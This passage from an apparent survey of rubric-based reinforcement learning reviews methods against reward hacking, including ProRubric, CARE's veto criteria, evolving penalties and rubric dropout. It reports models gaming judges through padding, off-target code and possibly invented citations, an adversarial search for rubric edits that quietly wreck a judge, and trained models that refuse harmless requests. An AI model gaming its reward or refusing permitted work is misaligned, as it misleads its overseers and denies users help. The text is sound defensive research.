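| Additive rubric | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive rubric, tighter limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive rubric, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
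| Original checklist, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

The additive rubric raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric raised coverage further and recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, but appropriateness was still 17.3 points lower than in the untrained model. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 untrained, 29.5 with the additive rubric and 45.8 with ProRubric.

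On one benchmark prompt, "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the additive rubric wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. The ProRubric model wrote 5,277 characters and passed both.

The untrained model's lead on appropriateness comes partly from short, cautious answers that omit much of what HealthBench requires. Two judges that compared the models' answers without a rubric disagreed about which were better overall. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model's answer over the untrained model's in 67% of medical pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

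DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, so it isn't a fully independent judge. In the one run where another model wrote the groups, appropriateness changed by less than two points. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, appropriateness was 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the model trained on the additive rubric and 20.3 for the one trained on ProRubric. Training on the original criteria, grouped but otherwise unchanged, gave 22.4, slightly higher than ProRubric.

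All these runs used the same lenient training judge. A judge from its family passed 27.5% of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro found unmet in the untrained model's answers, and about 45% after additive training. Mahmoud and colleagues' findings suggest that a stronger training judge might have reduced the damage even with the same rubric.

ProRubric also helped in other subjects. On a separate set of four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science with additive training and 3.7 with ProRubric, and by 7.1 and 0.3 points in dialogue. In creative and other writing, it rose by 16.0 points with additive training and 24.3 with ProRubric. ProRubric scored slightly lower than additive training on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions (61.1 against 62.9), because its answers sometimes left out niche items that an exhaustive list would include.

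Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, was a strong alternative to ProRubric. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric's coverage. The examples were the best of six samples according to a rubric, so rubric scores did less harm when used to select examples than when used as a reward. But fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

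### Why shorter answers weren't enough

Cutting answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness (27.1 instead of 26.0), presumably because the model had learned to include too much irrelevant material at any length. ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and still scored almost ten points higher, so length alone can't explain the collapse in appropriateness.

Length may still matter, because even the shortened answers averaged more than twice the length of the untrained model's. Another control was a penalty for moving too far from the untrained model (a KL penalty). At its strongest setting, the penalty kept the additive model's answers to 4,100 characters and its appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

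With a weaker penalty, the choice of rubric made a large difference. ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the additive rubric reached 27.9 and 27.7. ProRubric with this penalty looks better than ProRubric alone for a developer unwilling to give up much appropriateness.

### What grouping and failure clauses contributed

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of ProRubric's 10.8 points. Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered the score in all three pairs of runs, by 4.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points (2.3 on average), but three pairs are too few to rule out chance. The removal was also incomplete, because it deleted only sentences with recognisable failure wording.

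A version with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, so the benefit doesn't depend on a strict all-or-nothing rule. When the training judge instead read the original, unrewritten checklist and gave each answer one mark from 1 to 10, the score was 36.7, level with ProRubric. In medicine, the important change was to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

This complicates the usual advice to grade criteria one at a time. Separate grading makes each verdict easier to check, but summing the verdicts gives the model many small, independent rewards to collect. The results were different in science, where grouping the original criteria, rewriting them one by one or giving one overall mark each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a specific derivation, and combining them into clearer paragraphs seems to have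 helped the judge.

The most ordinary wording change in the study added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It raised the additive model's appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, the score rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall in either case.

Even so, the criterion is imprecise and seems to have worked as a rough penalty on padding. The training judge seems to have applied it mainly to added material. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after the researchers inserted extra terms from the rubric, but only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of the judge's failing grades on unaltered answers as unwarranted. The paper leaves the criterion out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates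 the physician criteria used in the test.

### Anti-hacking criteria with a veto

ProRubric and RubricArmor make all their repairs before training, and RubricArmor's rubrics also did well as training rewards. But nobody knows beforehand which exploits the model will find. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric during training instead, as Dai and colleagues do.

GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer for every prompt while able to see the rubric. At each training step, the judge compares the highest-scoring new answer with this reference and checks whether the new answer meets, in substance, each criterion it got credit for. If it doesn't, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds an anti-hacking criterion. If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a new or sharper criterion.

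For example, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model wrote Python code. The new criterion requires a broadcast script and rules out code.

An answer that breaks any anti-hacking criterion gets no reward at all. With $r(y,\mathcal R)$ for the share of criteria that answer $y$ meets, and $s_c(y)$ for the verdict on anti-hacking criterion $c$, the reward is

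$$r_{\text{veto}}(y,\mathcal R)=r(y,\mathcal R)\prod_{c\in\mathcal R^{\text{Resist}}}s_c(y).$$

This is stricter than ProRubric's failure clause, which removes the points for only one group. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on benchmarks that weren't used in training. Arena-Hard 2.0 measures win rate on difficult chat prompts, and the other two measure how well a model follows instructions.

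| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric plus two general anti-hacking criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| New anti-hacking criteria, no veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New anti-hacking criteria with veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| The same, without the reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Sharper quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
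| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Using the anti-hacking criteria as a veto improved all three scores compared with averaging them into the total. The evidence for writing new anti-hacking criteria during training is less consistent, since two general criteria fixed from the start did slightly better on FollowBench than the new ones. Most of CARE's gain on Arena-Hard came from the sharper quality criteria.

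CARE's advantage does not seem to come from style. With Arena-Hard's style correction, CARE's score rises from 10.7 to 11.8, while the fixed rubric's score stays near 2.

The judge was unreliable at detecting exploits without a reference answer. Other strong models agreed with 95% of its decisions when it had the reference and 65% when it didn't. A wrong decision is especially harmful when the new criterion is a veto, because it can give good answers a zero. Without references, CARE did worse than the unrepaired rubric on InfoBench and FollowBench. This matches RubricArmor's result that repairs for unconfirmed defects do harm.

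Li and colleagues also tracked how often the model's answers beat GPT-4.1's on 300 further prompts from the same collection. With the fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With the two general criteria, it began to fall around step 220. With CARE, it was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%, though it might also fall with more training.

Training tested the repaired wording only briefly. Each repair applies to one prompt, and training returned to a prompt about every 94 steps, so most repairs had at most two more chances to take effect. Some new criteria have obvious loopholes. For a question about music and plant growth, CARE required "at least two named studies or experiments". A model could satisfy that by inventing them, and the judge may not notice.

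CARE takes a lot of work to set up and a lot of computation to run. It needs a reference answer for every prompt, and the developers kept only those that both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 accepted, about 9,000 of 10,000. At 96 prompts per step, a 300-step run requires about 28,800 comparisons with reference answers on top of the normal grading. Li and colleagues suggest running these comparisons less often. The method can't be used where no good reference answer exists.

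Both the veto and the anti-hacking criterion had precedents. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier methods Rubric Anchors (2025) and RIFL used veto-style rewards. The two general criteria in the table follow RLCF, a 2025 method that trains models on checklists.

### Penalties written as exploits appear

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also adds criteria during training, but these subtract points instead of acting as a veto. The penalties are written criteria that an LLM judge applies, but the main reward comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences, so the study is only indirect evidence about repairing a rubric.

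Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may add one penalty for a flaw that the reward model seems to favour. With $h_j$ equal to 1 when the judge finds flaw $j$, and $\mathcal B_t$ for the penalties in force at step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t}h_j(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt or conversation and $y$ the answer. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

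The instructions for the model that drafts the penalties are useful to anyone writing a false-positive anchor or a negative criterion:

- Target only flaws found in the higher-scoring answers. The reward already discourages those in the lower-scoring ones.
- Describe a flaw that makes the answer worse for its reader, not a neutral habit of style.
- Make it possible to check the flaw in one answer, without comparing it with others.
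- Keep the wording narrow enough that a normal good answer won't trigger it.
- Don't repeat an existing penalty in different words.
- Propose nothing if there is no clear flaw. "An empty list is always better than placing a penalty on genuine quality."

The system also discards a proposal unless the flaw appears in answers to at least two prompts, and a second check looks for duplicates.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling replies and short stories, with one run per setting. On MindEval, a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the model trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. The model trained with penalties peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. On a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100, the late averages were 56.0 without penalties and 60.8 with them. In both tasks, the reward model gave lower scores to answers from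 the runs with penalties, although the benchmarks scored them higher.

The language model that proposed the penalties was also the benchmark judge, but two other judges rescored the counselling conversations and found advantages about as large or larger. The biggest improvement was in natural, unformulaic communication, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. Clinical accuracy rose much less, from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties seem to have mainly reduced repetitive style.

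Some of that repetition was extreme. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The share of "Okay" replies also rose in the penalised run, despite penalties for other habits, until a penalty for that specific opening took effect.

The drafting rules didn't always work. Five of the 20 counselling penalties apply to much the same behaviour, explaining at length why a technique helps. If all five were in force, a reply could lose 2.5 points for one explanation, when the average reward-model score late in training was about 1. Such a reply might be too long, but a client may want to know why an exercise works. The study doesn't measure how often good replies are penalised.

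The researchers also tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers to its 30,000 training examples, with a penalty-free answer preferred in every new pair. The new model was no more resistant to exploits. The scores it gave rose while MindEval scores fell. Most of the exploits were different ones, so even a thorough list of past exploits may not protect the next run.

The penalties require one extra judge call per answer, which can check the whole list. The drafting model runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it. The method reacts only after a habit has appeared in several answers, so the model will already have partly learned it.

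### Leaving the wording alone

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the wording of the criteria unchanged but randomly removes some of each prompt's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. The same criteria apply to all answers to a prompt within a step, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Suppose one answer beats its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both answers average a 5-point advantage. But the first answer's advantage is either 10 or 0, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. An answer that depends on one trick therefore gets a much less reliable reward. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

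GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing half of the rubric criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA and from 28.2 to 30.1 on the hard version of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini also credited fewer criteria that Claude rejected. Smaller models usually gained less, and one setting showed no gain. Each setting had only one run.

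Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it removed. On the medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none. The weak training judge also matters, because Mahmoud and colleagues found much less exploitation with a stronger one.

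Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria both reward a tidy summary, removing one leaves the other in place. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together improved results on both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than using the ordinary rubric. Changing the weights didn't help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* either.

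Dropout takes one line of code and no extra judge calls, but it can't add a missing requirement. If no criterion mentions needless tests, no random selection of criteria will penalise them, whereas a failure clause can.

Stopping training at the peak score is another cheap option, and it would have given much of dropout's benefit. The best HealthBench scores during training were almost equal, 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it. Finding the peak requires a reference judge, and the one in this study cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, although it only had to score periodic samples. In the counselling experiment, the model trained with penalties had the higher peak, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched it.

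None of these experiments compares rewording with dropout on the same model, prompts and judges. If the two were combined, dropout would have little to remove from ProRubric, which has only two to five groups, because dropout always keeps at least three criteria. With CARE, randomly dropping an anti-hacking criterion would suspend its veto for that step, so those criteria would probably have to be exempt from dropout.

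## Side effects: what else changes when a rubric is edited

Studies so far have mostly measured whether an edit fixed the fault it targeted. An edit can also change a judge's scores for answers without that fault. For example, the PReMISE repairs slightly lowered agreement between judges.

### Better on the benchmark, worse elsewhere

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (also titled *When Rubrics Backfire*), Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest side effect that a natural-looking edit could have. They set up four pairs of preference datasets, each with a benchmark, on which a developer would check a new rubric, and a target, on which the developer would then use the rubric unchecked. The judge, Qwen3-14B, chose between two answers, and its accuracy is the share of choices that match the recorded human preference.

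In the worst case, the edited rubric cut the judge's accuracy on the target from 82.6% to 54.7%, little better than chance. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, so a developer would have accepted the edit.

Edits like this rarely happen by accident. This one came from an automatic search for wording that would lower accuracy on the target without lowering it on the benchmark. Two other sets of rubrics give a better idea of the ordinary risk, one tuned on the benchmark alone and one reworded without any feedback on performance. The table shows accuracy on the target, and each row's name gives the benchmark first and the target second.

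| Datasets | Original rubric | Tuned on the benchmark | Rewritten without feedback | Result of the harmful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 80.2% | 54.7% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 67.7% | 62.7% |

All eight rubrics in the two middle columns scored higher than the original on their benchmarks, but seven scored lower than it on the target. The average loss was 1.2 points for tuning and 3.0 for rewriting without feedback. These losses may be partly noise, but for an honest author they are a more realistic estimate than 27.9 points.

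Reading the new rubric doesn't protect against harmful edits, because in blind comparisons both people and language models tended to prefer the harmful rubrics to the originals. Taking a majority vote of three judges only reduced the loss on SafeRLHF-RMB from 27.9 to 25.7 points, because the wording misled the other judges in a similar way. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark reduced the loss on Ultra-Real from 9.5 to 4.3 points but didn't reduce the loss on SafeRLHF-RMB.

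### How an average hides the loss

A benchmark score is an average over different kinds of prompts. If $\pi_k$ is the share of prompts of kind $k$, and an edit changes accuracy on that kind by $\Delta A_k$, the overall change is

$$\Delta A=\sum_k \pi_k\,\Delta A_k.$$

Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts ask for a table, and a rubric edit against needless formatting corrects 30 decisions on the other 960 prompts but makes 20 decisions on the table prompts wrong. Overall accuracy rises by one point, while accuracy on the table prompts falls by 50. If half the prompts in the target set ask for tables, the same edit lowers accuracy there by about 23 points. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of prompt would reveal the problem in this benchmark, but not in one with no requests for tables.

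The damage can also reach models trained on the judge's choices. Ding and colleagues had the judge label pairs of answers with the original rubric and with the harmful one, then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on each set of labels to prefer the chosen answers. They did this for Ultra-Real and Anthropic-SafeRLHF, where the harmful rubric lowered accuracy by only 9.5 and 7.1 points. When the labels came from the target, an outside judge preferred the copy trained with the harmful rubric in 40.2% and 41.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

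More surprisingly, the harm also appeared on the benchmark, where the judge's accuracy hadn't fallen. When training and testing both used the benchmark data, the win rates were 43.1% and 33.7%. One likely reason is that two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes. Mistakes with no consistent direction partly cancel out in training, but if most of them favour the shorter answer, the model learns to be brief.

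One of the study's examples fits this explanation. A user asks a technical question and wants a short answer. The judge prefers the more complete of two replies under the original rubric, but switches under the edited one to a minimal reply that leaves out useful information. The model trained on such choices gives one-token answers even where a brief explanation would be better. In the harmlessness data, the edited rubric counts not engaging as the safest choice, and the trained model refuses harmless requests.

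### The same rule in a longer list

Editing a rubric can also change how a judge applies the unedited criteria. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a Princeton University study, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether answers broke any of 57 rules, a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges checked each of 500 conversations against the whole list and also against each rule in a separate call.

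One user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and doesn't want to be told to consult a doctor. The answer gives a dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full list, and almost all of these changes were towards more lenient judgments. Many of the large changes were in rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational", but judges also became more lenient about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and preventing imminent harm.

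To measure the effect on the overall verdict, Liao and colleagues count "yes, there is a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A judge is inconsistent on conversation $s$ if its verdict on the whole list, $Y_C(s)$, differs from the highest of its separate verdicts $Y_i(s)$:

$$Y_C(s)\neq\max_i Y_i(s).$$

Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57.

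Some of that growth comes simply from checking more rules. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks and its errors are independent, it makes at least one false report 4% of the time with two rules and 68% of the time with 57 rules. Even a judge that read the full list perfectly would then look very inconsistent. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency.

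Leniency is sometimes right, and the study has no correct verdicts to check it against. The list includes "Be concise and conversational" but also "Adapt length and structure to user objectives". A judge given only the first rule may fail a long answer that the second one justifies. Leniency is harder to defend in the melatonin case, because no other rule on the list clearly permits that advice.

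Requiring the judge to give a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency in three judges but increased it in two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same reply, so the inconsistency came from how they read individual rules rather than how they combined their findings.

Training worked better. After Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on the whole list of rules match its separate verdicts on each rule, inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the whole-list verdicts but only 3.7% of the separate ones. The judge became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the separate verdicts could be the mistaken ones.

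Clearer rules also helped, with no change to the judge. The researchers used an automatic process to remove ambiguity from the list and kept the best two of ten revisions. On new conversations, these corrected 17.8% and 21.4% of cases and made 4.0% newly inconsistent. Both revised lists specify which rules take priority and when a rule doesn't apply. Priorities alone are less dependable. Adding OpenAI's five levels of authority to the original list helped three judges and hurt two.

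A clause that works when tested alone may have less effect as the tenth addition to a long rubric, and it may also make the judge more lenient about the nine before it. This is an inference from the study, which varied the number of whole rules and not the number of clauses in a criterion. Still, an author who adds clauses one at a time should repeat the earlier tests on the complete rubric after each addition. The author should also try removing old clauses one by one, and leave out any whose removal doesn't change a verdict.

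### What helps one judge can hurt another

Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids much of this interference. Huynh and colleagues measured how much it helps by comparing LLM judges with human graders on student essays and on InfoBench, where graders answer yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions.

Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, compares the order in which people and the judge put each pair of answers:

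$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_p)(C+D+T_j)}}.$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that people and the judge put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_p$ is the number of pairs tied only in people's scores, and $T_j$ is the number tied only in the judge's. The result is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
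| InfoBench: separate calls instead of one | 0.167 → 0.464 | 0.166 → 0.445 |
| InfoBench, overall mark: three examples added | 0.536 → 0.585* | 0.470 → 0.578* |
| Essay task 1, word choice: examples and context added | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |
| Essay task 6, content: examples and context added | 0.610 → 0.676 | 0.680 → 0.694 |
| Essay task 1, overall mark: examples cut to three | 0.437 → 0.387 | 0.576 → 0.571* |
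| Essay task 6, overall mark: examples cut to three | 0.629 → 0.644 | 0.666 → 0.680 |

An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant.

The largest gain came from separate calls on InfoBench, where a judge that answered all the questions together leaned heavily towards "yes". In the Princeton study, the lenient answer was "no, there is no violation". Judges in both studies therefore became more lenient when they had more to check at once, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". There were exceptions, such as essay task 4, where GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more about content when it graded all the criteria together.

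Examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement on word choice in the first essay task but lowered Llama's. Reducing the number of examples from the original 10–18 to three hurt GPT-4o on that task but helped both judges on another. Splitting an overall judgement into parts also didn't reliably help. On InfoBench, even judging each requirement in a separate call agreed with people less than a single overall mark did, perhaps because the share of "yes" answers weights every requirement equally.

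An edit can also make a judge more consistent with itself but less in agreement with people. On the first essay task, the added examples and context brought Llama's detailed marks closer to its own overall marks (0.685 to 0.711), but its agreement with people fell significantly on three of the five criteria. A rubric author who checks only the judge's consistency with itself would count that edit as an improvement.

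Both judges are old, and some of the edits changed several things at once, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a given edit will help today. They do show that a rubric's author needs to test each edit with the judge that will use the rubric.

### Defects that a repair can introduce

Some side effects come from faults in the new wording that an author could, in principle, find before running a judge. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists faults to look for. Three experts each examined 85 rubrics and sorted the problems into eight kinds. They agreed on 87% of labels in a final check.

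The researchers then tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could find the same defects in 50 other rubrics. They measured success by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged rubrics that have the defect) and recall $R$ (the share of defective rubrics that get flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Flagging every rubric can give a high F1 when a defect is common, so the table includes the approximate score for doing that. This score is calculated from the published frequencies, which are consistent with a sample of 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, and it assumes that the test set had the same mix. The example repairs are illustrative.

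| Defect | A repair that could cause it | Best model's F1 | F1 if every rubric is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Ignore headings that aren't useful" | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Several requirements in one | A clause on citations added to a criterion about clarity | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| No basis for checking a fact | "No credit for false citations", with no sources supplied | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Wrong aim or too rigid | A ban on tables, even if the user wants one | 0.78 | 0.54 |
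| Missing criterion | Removing a layout criterion that also covered a requested format | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Easy to game | "Cites three papers" in place of "well researched" | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Doesn't separate good from bad | A veto that gives most answers zero | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Repeated criterion | Two criteria that penalise the same list of papers | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The models' best score, 0.93 for subjective wording, is only a little better than flagging everything would achieve. They beat that baseline by much more on rigid criteria, which matter most for false rejects. But neither model correctly identified any rubric that was easy to game, the defect that most of these repairs are meant to remove. The sample probably contained only about four such rubrics, so this result is weak evidence of how often models would detect them in general. A simple measure of disagreement between judges scored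 0.40 on this defect, which is better but still poor.

Measuring a rubric's properties may be a better way to find its defects than asking a model. When Aich and colleagues planted a defect in a rubric, they could identify it from 17 measurements of the rubric 75.0% of the time, 18.3 percentage points more often than the model they asked directly.

Experts found criteria that were too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing in 63.2% of human-written rubrics and 20.0% of generated ones. Generated rubrics more often had subjective wording (86.7% against 52.6%) and criteria that combined several requirements (60.0% against 26.3%). A person who tightens a generated rubric should therefore watch especially for excessive strictness.

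The whole rubric needs checking after an edit, because a new clause can be sound on its own and still repeat a penalty from another criterion. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, checks the rubric as a whole for four defects: missing criteria, repeated criteria, ease of gaming, and failure to separate good answers from bad.

### When the user needs the marker

Users sometimes ask for the features that rubric clauses usually target. If someone takes six medicines and asks about every possible interaction, a complete answer has to cover 15 pairs. It will be long, and shortening it could remove the one dangerous combination. A clause that withholds credit for length might not count against this answer, but "prefer the shorter answer" would, especially with a judge that already favours concise answers.

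A judge that discounts the layout of a table also ignores something useful. A comparison of four phone contracts on price, data, roaming charges and notice period contains 16 facts. A table lines up these facts for readers, who would otherwise have to find them in paragraphs and line them up themselves.

Technical terms can be necessary too. A programmer needs the exact name of an error to search for it, and a tenant writing to a landlord may need the legal term for the notice they received. Replacing these terms with everyday words could make the answers easier to read but harder to use. The earlier clause against terms that an answer never applies would not penalize either term, but a general preference for plain language might.

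A rubric can handle many of these cases by stating an exception: "If the user requests a format, or the task needs one, judge whether the answer uses it well." The rule list in the Princeton study includes an instruction to use Markdown, so the requirement can also come from a developer. The judge then needs to see the developer's instructions as well as the question.

### A regression test for one edit

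A rubric needs regression tests like the ones software developers use to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For each prompt, the author prepares two good answers and two bad ones, and includes the surface marker, such as headings, in one answer of each pair. People should confirm which answers are good, because a judge that favors headings in its scoring may also favor them when it labels the test.

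The judge marks all four kinds of answer with both the old rubric and the new one. The table gives invented acceptance rates for an edit aimed at needless headings, assuming equal numbers of each kind.

| Rubric | Good, headings | Good, no headings | Bad, headings | Bad, no headings | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 85% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Edit A | 93% | 86% | 24% | 19% | 84% |
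| Edit B | 72% | 60% | 31% | 8% | 73% |
| Edit C | 58% | 85% | 22% | 20% | 75% |

Edit A works because the judge stops accepting bad answers for their headings and treats other answers much as before. Edit B makes the judge stricter about everything. Edit C makes it penalise headings wherever they appear. The judge's overall score with edit C is the same as with the original rubric, but false rejects have replaced false accepts. The test that Yin and colleagues used for citations couldn't have distinguished A from C, because every answer with a citation in that test was wrong.

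The four-way comparison assumes that an answer can be good without the marker, so prompts that need the marker belong in a separate group. If a user asks for a table, the judge should give a lower score to the version without one. An edit that makes the judge score both versions the same has made the rubric worse at grading that prompt.

The rubric's author should repeat the test in a second domain, taken from the work the rubric will grade. Ding and colleagues' second benchmark missed the largest loss, so an extra dataset on the same broad subject may not be enough. Repeating the test with a second judge shows whether the wording's effect depends on the model. Both judges need the complete rubric, split into calls as it will be in real use, because a clause may work differently on its own. Marking some answers twice with the old rubric shows how many verdicts change by chance.

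Small tests can't rule out a small increase in false rejects. If the old rubric accepts $n$ good answers and the new one rejects none of them, the true rate of new rejections could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That limit is about 10% with 30 answers and 2% with 150. The calculation applies separately to good answers with the marker and good answers without it.

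With 150 prompts in each of two domains, four answers per prompt, two judges and two rubrics, the test takes 4,800 gradings. That is a lot for a one-sentence edit, but far fewer than a training run needs. The author should set the limits for each group of answers before seeing the results, and apply them to each domain and judge separately, because an overall average could hide the loss the test is meant to find. If the edit fails and the author rewrites it, the next version needs some new held-out prompts.
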